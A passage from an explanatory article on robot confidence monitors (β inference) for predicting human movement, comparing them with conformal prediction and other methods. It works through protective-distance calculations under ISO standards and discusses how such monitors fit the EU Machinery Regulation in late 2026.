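The paper reports no significance tests for these differences. It labels its margins as standard errors, and if they are, the differences are no larger than the uncertainty. Some of the margins are so wide, though, that they may be standard deviations. The survey gives clearer support. On a five-point scale, participants rated how well the arm understood when they wanted to guide it at 4.7 with the correction and 3.7 without it, a statistically significant difference.

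However, participants rated the self-correcting arm's safety at 3.7, compared with 4.3 for an arm that moved only when they guided it and 4.1 for one that never approached them, though these differences were not clearly significant. One participant said that an arm that sometimes avoided her and sometimes came toward her felt unsafe. Guiding the arm by hand throughout took 64 seconds instead of 167, but required more than three times as much energy.

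The correction can only switch between intentions on a fixed list, a limitation Huang and colleagues acknowledge. If someone reaches past the arm for a phone, the system can only classify the movement as a request for help or a move to a work area. Unlike a low β, its "abnormal" state doesn't indicate that every available explanation fits poorly.

### How the methods compare with β inference

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it detects |
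|---|---|---|---|
| β inference | A value for each possible action | Nothing about real behaviour unless a listed model is right | Actions that are unlikely under every listed goal |
| Conformal prediction | Past errors from the same conditions | The chosen miss rate, averaged over people and situations | Nothing while the robot runs |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Recent errors for the person nearby | The chosen miss rate in the long run, one step ahead | Errors larger than the current region |
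| Regret | The robot's planner and a record of what people did | Nothing | Errors that led to a worse decision, after the event |
| Detection of unfamiliar scenes | The predictor's training data | Usually nothing | Scenes unlike the training data |
| Calibration | Recordings labelled with the correct answer | Accurate confidence on average, in similar conditions | Nothing by itself, but it makes a threshold meaningful |
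| Intention tracking with self-correction | A fixed list of intentions | Nothing | A switch between listed intentions |

Adaptive conformal prediction is the closest alternative to β inference. It works with any predictor and offers a limited guarantee, but its single radius contains no information about direction. After the two steps north in the example, the region covers a step north and a step south equally, even if a wall blocks the way south. β inference keeps using the model as confidence in it falls, so the wider predictions are still weighted toward the person's likely goal. If it considers more than one goal, it can also detect that she has changed her destination, whereas the conformal method would record only a series of misses until the predictor adjusted.

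Designers could combine a confidence monitor with conformal prediction, which accepts any predictor, including one that adapts β. They could use β to shape the prediction and past errors to set the size of the margin around it. Those errors would have to come from encounters with the robot itself, running the same planner, because people may behave differently around a robot that gives them more room.

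## How would a monitor work with certified safety functions in a shared workspace?

In a factory or warehouse, a confidence monitor would usually be added to a robot that already has certified safety functions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A common example is a laser scanner that makes the robot stop when someone comes too close. The scanner needs only the person's position, but the monitor also needs a prediction of their behaviour, so designers have to decide how much of the robot's safety may depend on the monitor.

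### Four layers

One workable design puts the monitor between the planner and two kinds of protection:

| Layer | What it does | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal planner | Chooses a route and speed for the task | She acts roughly as the human behaviour model predicts |
| Confidence monitor | Estimates β and sets the planner's margins and speed limit | One of the β values on its list describes her behaviour |
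| Safety controller | Brakes or steers when the robot reaches the edge of the unsafe zone | She keeps within a set range of actions |
| Protective stop | Halts the robot when she is too close | She approaches no faster than a fixed speed |

Suppose a mobile robot and a person are about to cross paths in a warehouse. While the person walks as predicted, the planner keeps the robot at its normal speed and margin. If the person turns off the predicted path, β falls, and the planner has to slow the robot and leave more room. If the robot still gets too close, the safety controller steers it away. The protective stop acts only if these measures fail, and it doesn't use β.

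A protective stop is automatic, while an emergency stop usually needs someone to press a button. ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, covers the two in separate clauses (ISO, 2025). The Machinery Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

The protective stop needs its own sensors and processor, separate from the monitor's. Suppose the monitor and the stop each miss one dangerous approach in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will miss the same approach about once in a million approaches. If a shared camera causes every miss, both will miss the same approach once in 1,000, and the second layer will add no protection.

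Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, built a system that similarly separates proposing an action from approving it. A four-legged robot with a camera shares what it sees with a small robot car that has no camera. One AI model describes the scene and another proposes an action, such as proceeding or holding still. A separate program then calculates where each robot could go over the next 1.5 seconds, and only this program can approve a movement. However, it gets its map of obstacles from the model that describes the scene, so an error by that model can affect both the proposal and the check. Dwedar and colleagues also acknowledge that their central server is a single point of failure.

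A planner can waste time if it ignores the layers that may override it. *SHARP* (2022), a planning method by Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, includes the expected loss of performance from future overrides when it compares plans. Suppose a short route saves three seconds but has a 20% chance of triggering an emergency manoeuvre that adds 20 seconds. The expected delay is four seconds, so the longer route is better, but at a 10% chance the short route would be better. In simulations based on recorded traffic, SHARP performed better than a planner that ignored overrides. SHARP still uses a model of the person to estimate the chance of an override, so a designer could raise that estimate when confidence in the model is low.

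### Responses to low confidence

The simplest response is to widen the margin around the person, which leaves the robot less space. In an aisle 2 metres wide, someone 0.5 metres wide who walks along one wall leaves 1.5 metres free. A robot 0.6 metres wide can pass with a margin of up to 0.9 metres, but with a margin of 1 metre it has to wait or turn back. Widening the margin can also cause harm if it pushes the robot toward someone else, or if it happens so suddenly that no acceptable route remains.

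Slowing down makes it easier for a robot to stop, but it takes time and can be dangerous because the robot spends longer in people's way. Crossing a 2-metre walkway takes two seconds at 1 metre per second and four seconds at half that speed. A car that slows abruptly may also surprise the driver behind.

The robot can instead switch to a simpler predictor, such as one that assumes people will keep walking in the same direction. This loses information about where they are going and is not necessarily more cautious. It predicts that someone standing still will stay there, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second could be 3.2 metres away after two seconds. The range of positions it predicts therefore has to widen with time.

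A low β also shows only that the current model fits badly, and the replacement may not fit any better, so the robot should score both on the same observations. In the earlier example, a person walks ten steps east and then two north. Suppose the simple predictor gives a 70% chance of repeating the last direction and 10% for each of the other three. It then gives the two steps north a joint probability of 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. The goal-based model with β = 2 gives them 0.086 × 0.057, or about 0.5%, so they are about 14 times as likely under the simple predictor. Her steps east were more likely under the goal-based model.

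If the robot switches models every time the evidence favours a different one, its plans may jump back and forth. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds. For instance, the robot could stop using a model when its belief in that model falls below 0.3 and return to it only when the belief rises above 0.7. Sudden changes of plan matter even when nobody gets hurt, because the Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to limit the psychological stress of sharing a space with a machine.

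Stopping delays the robot's work the most. Dwedar and colleagues' system withheld movement in 60.2% of its decisions overall and in 43.6% of those it made in an office where nothing was moving nearby. Some of the decisions to withhold movement were clearly right, including all 361 at the top of a stairwell, where there was no object to hit but the robot could have fallen. But workers may try to bypass a safeguard that keeps stopping a machine for no visible reason.

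Stopping can also be dangerous. A drone would fall if it cut power to its rotors in mid-air, and a robot arm that has trapped someone's hand may keep it trapped if it freezes. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and forbids a machine from dropping what it is holding.

The robot could also ask the person what she intends. This suits a robot arm learning a preference, which can wait in a safe position for an answer. Asking helps little in a near-collision, because she can walk 3.2 metres in the two seconds it takes to ask and answer a question. A question can also distract someone who is carrying something hot or watching another machine. The regulation requires some robots to communicate their planned actions in a way that operators understand, and doing this early may make a question unnecessary.

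### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring already lets people and moving robots share factory space without estimating what the people want. The robot may move as long as it stays at least a protective distance from everyone. This distance must be large enough for the robot to stop before contact.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots from 2016, gives the distance as

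$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

This calculation is for a robot that moves toward a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds. One column assumes that the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the value in the 2016 specification for systems that did not monitor the person's speed. The other assumes 0.5 metres per second, which a monitor might use if the person had been moving slowly.

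| Term | What it covers | Person at 1.6 m/s | Person at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Her movement until the robot has stopped | 0.80 m | 0.25 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0 | 0 |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
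| S_p | Protective distance | 1.30 m | 0.75 m |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 sets out the separation distance in a normative annex, so anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply that annex. Designers should check each term and default value against it instead of relying on the 2016 formula.

Two simplifications make the example optimistic. A scanner near the floor may detect only a person's legs, and an outstretched arm can be much closer to the robot. Allowing 0.85 metres for this would raise the distance from 1.3 to 2.15 metres. Real stopping distances also depend on the robot's load and pose, so a designer would use the longest one that can occur.

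Now suppose the robot uses the 0.75-metre distance, but she is walking at 1.6 metres per second. In the half-second the robot needs to stop, she would cover 0.8 metres and the robot 0.3, a total of 1.1 metres, so they collide. With exact position measurements, contact comes 0.31 seconds after the robot detects that she is too close, while it is still moving at about 0.48 metres per second. Even if she was 0.2 metres farther away than the sensors indicated, they would still collide. With the 1.3-metre distance and exact measurements, the robot would stop with 0.2 metres to spare.

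The robot can get nearly the same reduction as in the second column by slowing down, without assuming that she will approach slowly. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking force, it stops 0.2 seconds after it starts braking. While it reacts and brakes, she covers 0.48 metres at 1.6 metres per second. The robot covers 0.05 metres while reacting and another 0.05 while braking. With the same allowance for error, the distance is 0.78 metres.

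Large AI models can also take a long time to process a scene, which delays the robot's reaction. Dwedar and colleagues estimate a delay of about 1.2 seconds in their system, including 0.75 seconds for the model that describes the camera image. These are design estimates, not measurements. Increasing the reaction time from 0.1 to 1.2 seconds would increase the protective distance in the example from 1.3 to 4.16 metres. Such a model may help the planner, but it is poorly suited to triggering a protective stop in a busy workspace.

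### May confidence shorten the distance?

Designers could let a robot use a shorter protective distance when it is confident that someone will approach slowly. Alternatively, they could fix the certified distance and use the monitor only to make the robot more cautious.

The argument for shortening the distance is that worst-case assumptions require a lot of space. A circle with a radius of 1.3 metres covers three times the area of one with a radius of 0.75 metres, and a robot that stops whenever someone enters the larger circle may get little done. Tian and colleagues shrank their unsafe zone for the same reason and had no collisions in their simulations.

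A supporter of this approach can also point out that the certified distance assumes people move no faster than 1.6 metres per second. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres while the robot stopped, and the two would collide even with a 1.3-metre distance. If a fixed assumption is acceptable without being certain, a more accurate one based on the person in front of the robot might be acceptable too.

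A monitor can react too late, as it did with the driver who braked harder than the robot had allowed for. If a worker is walking slowly 1 metre from the robot and speeds up to 1.6 metres per second, the robot needs 1.1 metres to stop and has only 1, however quickly the monitor reacts. Measuring her speed has the same limitation, because it can't show how fast she will be moving half a second later.

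It would also be hard to show that the shorter distance is safe enough. Many robot safety functions must meet performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Performance levels cover the reliability of equipment, not whether people behave as assumed, but they give an idea of how rare failures would need to be. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation.

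If the monitor can only add caution, its mistakes are easier to tolerate. The robot still keeps 1.3 metres away when β is too high, and it loses time or room to work when β is too low. The extra caution can still cause harm in the ways described above, and the robot can't work closer than 1.3 metres even to predictable people.

Part of that loss is avoidable if confidence changes the robot's speed rather than the speed assumed for the person. When β falls, the robot slows to 0.5 metres per second before it gets near her. The safety function measures the robot's speed and applies the matching distance of 0.78 metres. If the robot failed to slow down, the function would apply the full 1.3 metres, so it does not rely on β. This seems the better arrangement wherever contact could injure someone.

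The answer may be different for a light, slow robot. ISO 10218-2 also covers power and force limiting, which allows the robot to touch people if the contact stays within set limits. If those limits hold at every speed the robot can reach, a shorter distance risks an unwelcome bump but not an injury, so β could reasonably help set that distance.

### Why detection confidence is not a measure of danger

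A robot may have several confidence values available, and they do not mean the same thing. Unlike β, an object detector's confidence describes how sure it is that it has recognised something. In their 2026 tests, Dwedar and colleagues found that detection confidence was a poor guide to danger:

| Object | Average detection confidence | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.87 | 0.91 m |
| Chair | 0.84 | 3.19 m |
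| Cabinet | 0.61 | 1.00 m |

People were the closest objects on average and the easiest to recognise. If the robot had used smaller margins for objects it recognised with more confidence, it would have left the least room around people.

Dwedar and colleagues then compared two predictors of the risk score for each moment. The lowest detection confidence explained about 9% of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest object explained about 37%. Risk also tended to be higher when confidence was higher, which is the opposite of the assumption behind a rule based on confidence alone.

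The evidence is limited. Dwedar and colleagues took the risk score from their own system, not from accidents or near-misses, so its link with distance may partly reflect how the system calculates risk. The recordings total 65 seconds from one laboratory, and at 30 decisions a second, neighbouring data points are nearly identical. The researchers expect the result to apply wherever a robot works out positions from a single camera, but they have not tested this elsewhere.

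The same caution applies to β, although the study did not measure it. Someone who moves predictably half a metre from a moving arm may be in more danger than someone who moves unpredictably across the room. A high β is a reason to trust the prediction, but the robot still needs to calculate how close it will come to the person and how hard it could hit them.

About 9% of the detections had no usable confidence value, and the system treated these as maximally uncertain instead of ignoring them. Similarly, a confidence monitor needs an explicit rule that switches the robot to low confidence when it loses track of a person. Fading alone would return the belief about β to its starting value, which may not be very cautious.

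### Standards and law in late 2026

ISO published the new edition of ISO 10218-2 in February 2025. According to its foreword, the standard incorporates the former content of ISO/TS 15066, although ISO (2025) still describes it on its website as complementing that specification. The sensor manufacturer SICK writes in *More safety for humans and machines* that the previous edition often required performance level d for every safety function, whereas the new one sets each function's level according to the risk.

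In Europe, a machine that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Both parts of the 2025 standard gained this status on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. But the citation falls under the old Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an April meeting of machinery experts, show that the European Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the new regulation.

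The regulation allows learned software in safety functions but puts some of it in the category with the strictest checks. This category covers safety components, and systems built into machines, that carry out safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to the draft minutes, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to check products) must assess everything in this category. For other listed products, such as ordinary devices that detect people, manufacturers can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the requirements.

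The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a trade website, points out that it is therefore unclear whether the category includes only systems that keep learning in use, or also networks whose training ended before delivery. A β monitor is also a doubtful case, because it updates its belief while the robot runs but its formula and list of β values stay fixed. A manufacturer could argue that the monitor doesn't evolve. That argument would be harder to make if the monitor scored predictions from a neural network that kept learning.

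Whether the monitor performs a safety function depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. If the assessment finds the robot acceptably safe with the monitor switched off, the monitor improves the robot's behaviour but the robot's safety does not depend on it. If the assessment relies on the monitor to slow the robot near people, a failure of the monitor increases the risk, so the monitor fits the regulation's definition of a safety function.

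The Machinery Regulation is also relevant to shortening the protective distance. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment, and a machine may not change its own settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that cuts its protective distance from 1.3 to 0.75 metres seems to make such a change. The manufacturer could reply that the robot is following a rule already in the risk assessment, such as using 0.75 metres whenever the belief in high β exceeds 0.9. But the manufacturer would still have to show that the rule does not create a hazard, and in the worked example it does. Adding distance or slowing down is much easier to reconcile with the regulation, as long as the extra caution is itself safe.

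If the monitor or anything connected to it does count as self-evolving, more requirements apply. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. A software-based safety system must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for one year. For a confidence monitor, useful records would include the observed actions, the belief about β and the resulting speed limit, so investigators could tell whether a collision followed a late drop in confidence or a failed stop.

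The EU's AI Act no longer applies its technical requirements for high-risk AI directly to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, gives the Commission until 2 August 2028 to add these requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full from January 2027.

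These rules exclude or only partly cover most robots in the confidence-monitor research. ISO 10218-2 excludes airborne robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, and does not cover the hazards of moving a robot on a mobile platform. The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles, and machines specially built for research and temporary use in a laboratory. A designer could still use the separation calculation for a drone or a household robot, but doing so would not certify the robot.

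Humanoid robots pose an additional problem because many fall over if they lose power. A safe stop may mean taking another step or lowering the robot to the floor, and both need working motors, sensors and balance software. The protective stop therefore depends on more of the robot than it does for an arm bolted to the floor. The distance calculation also has to include the space the robot needs to come to rest or, if its balance fails, to fall. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.
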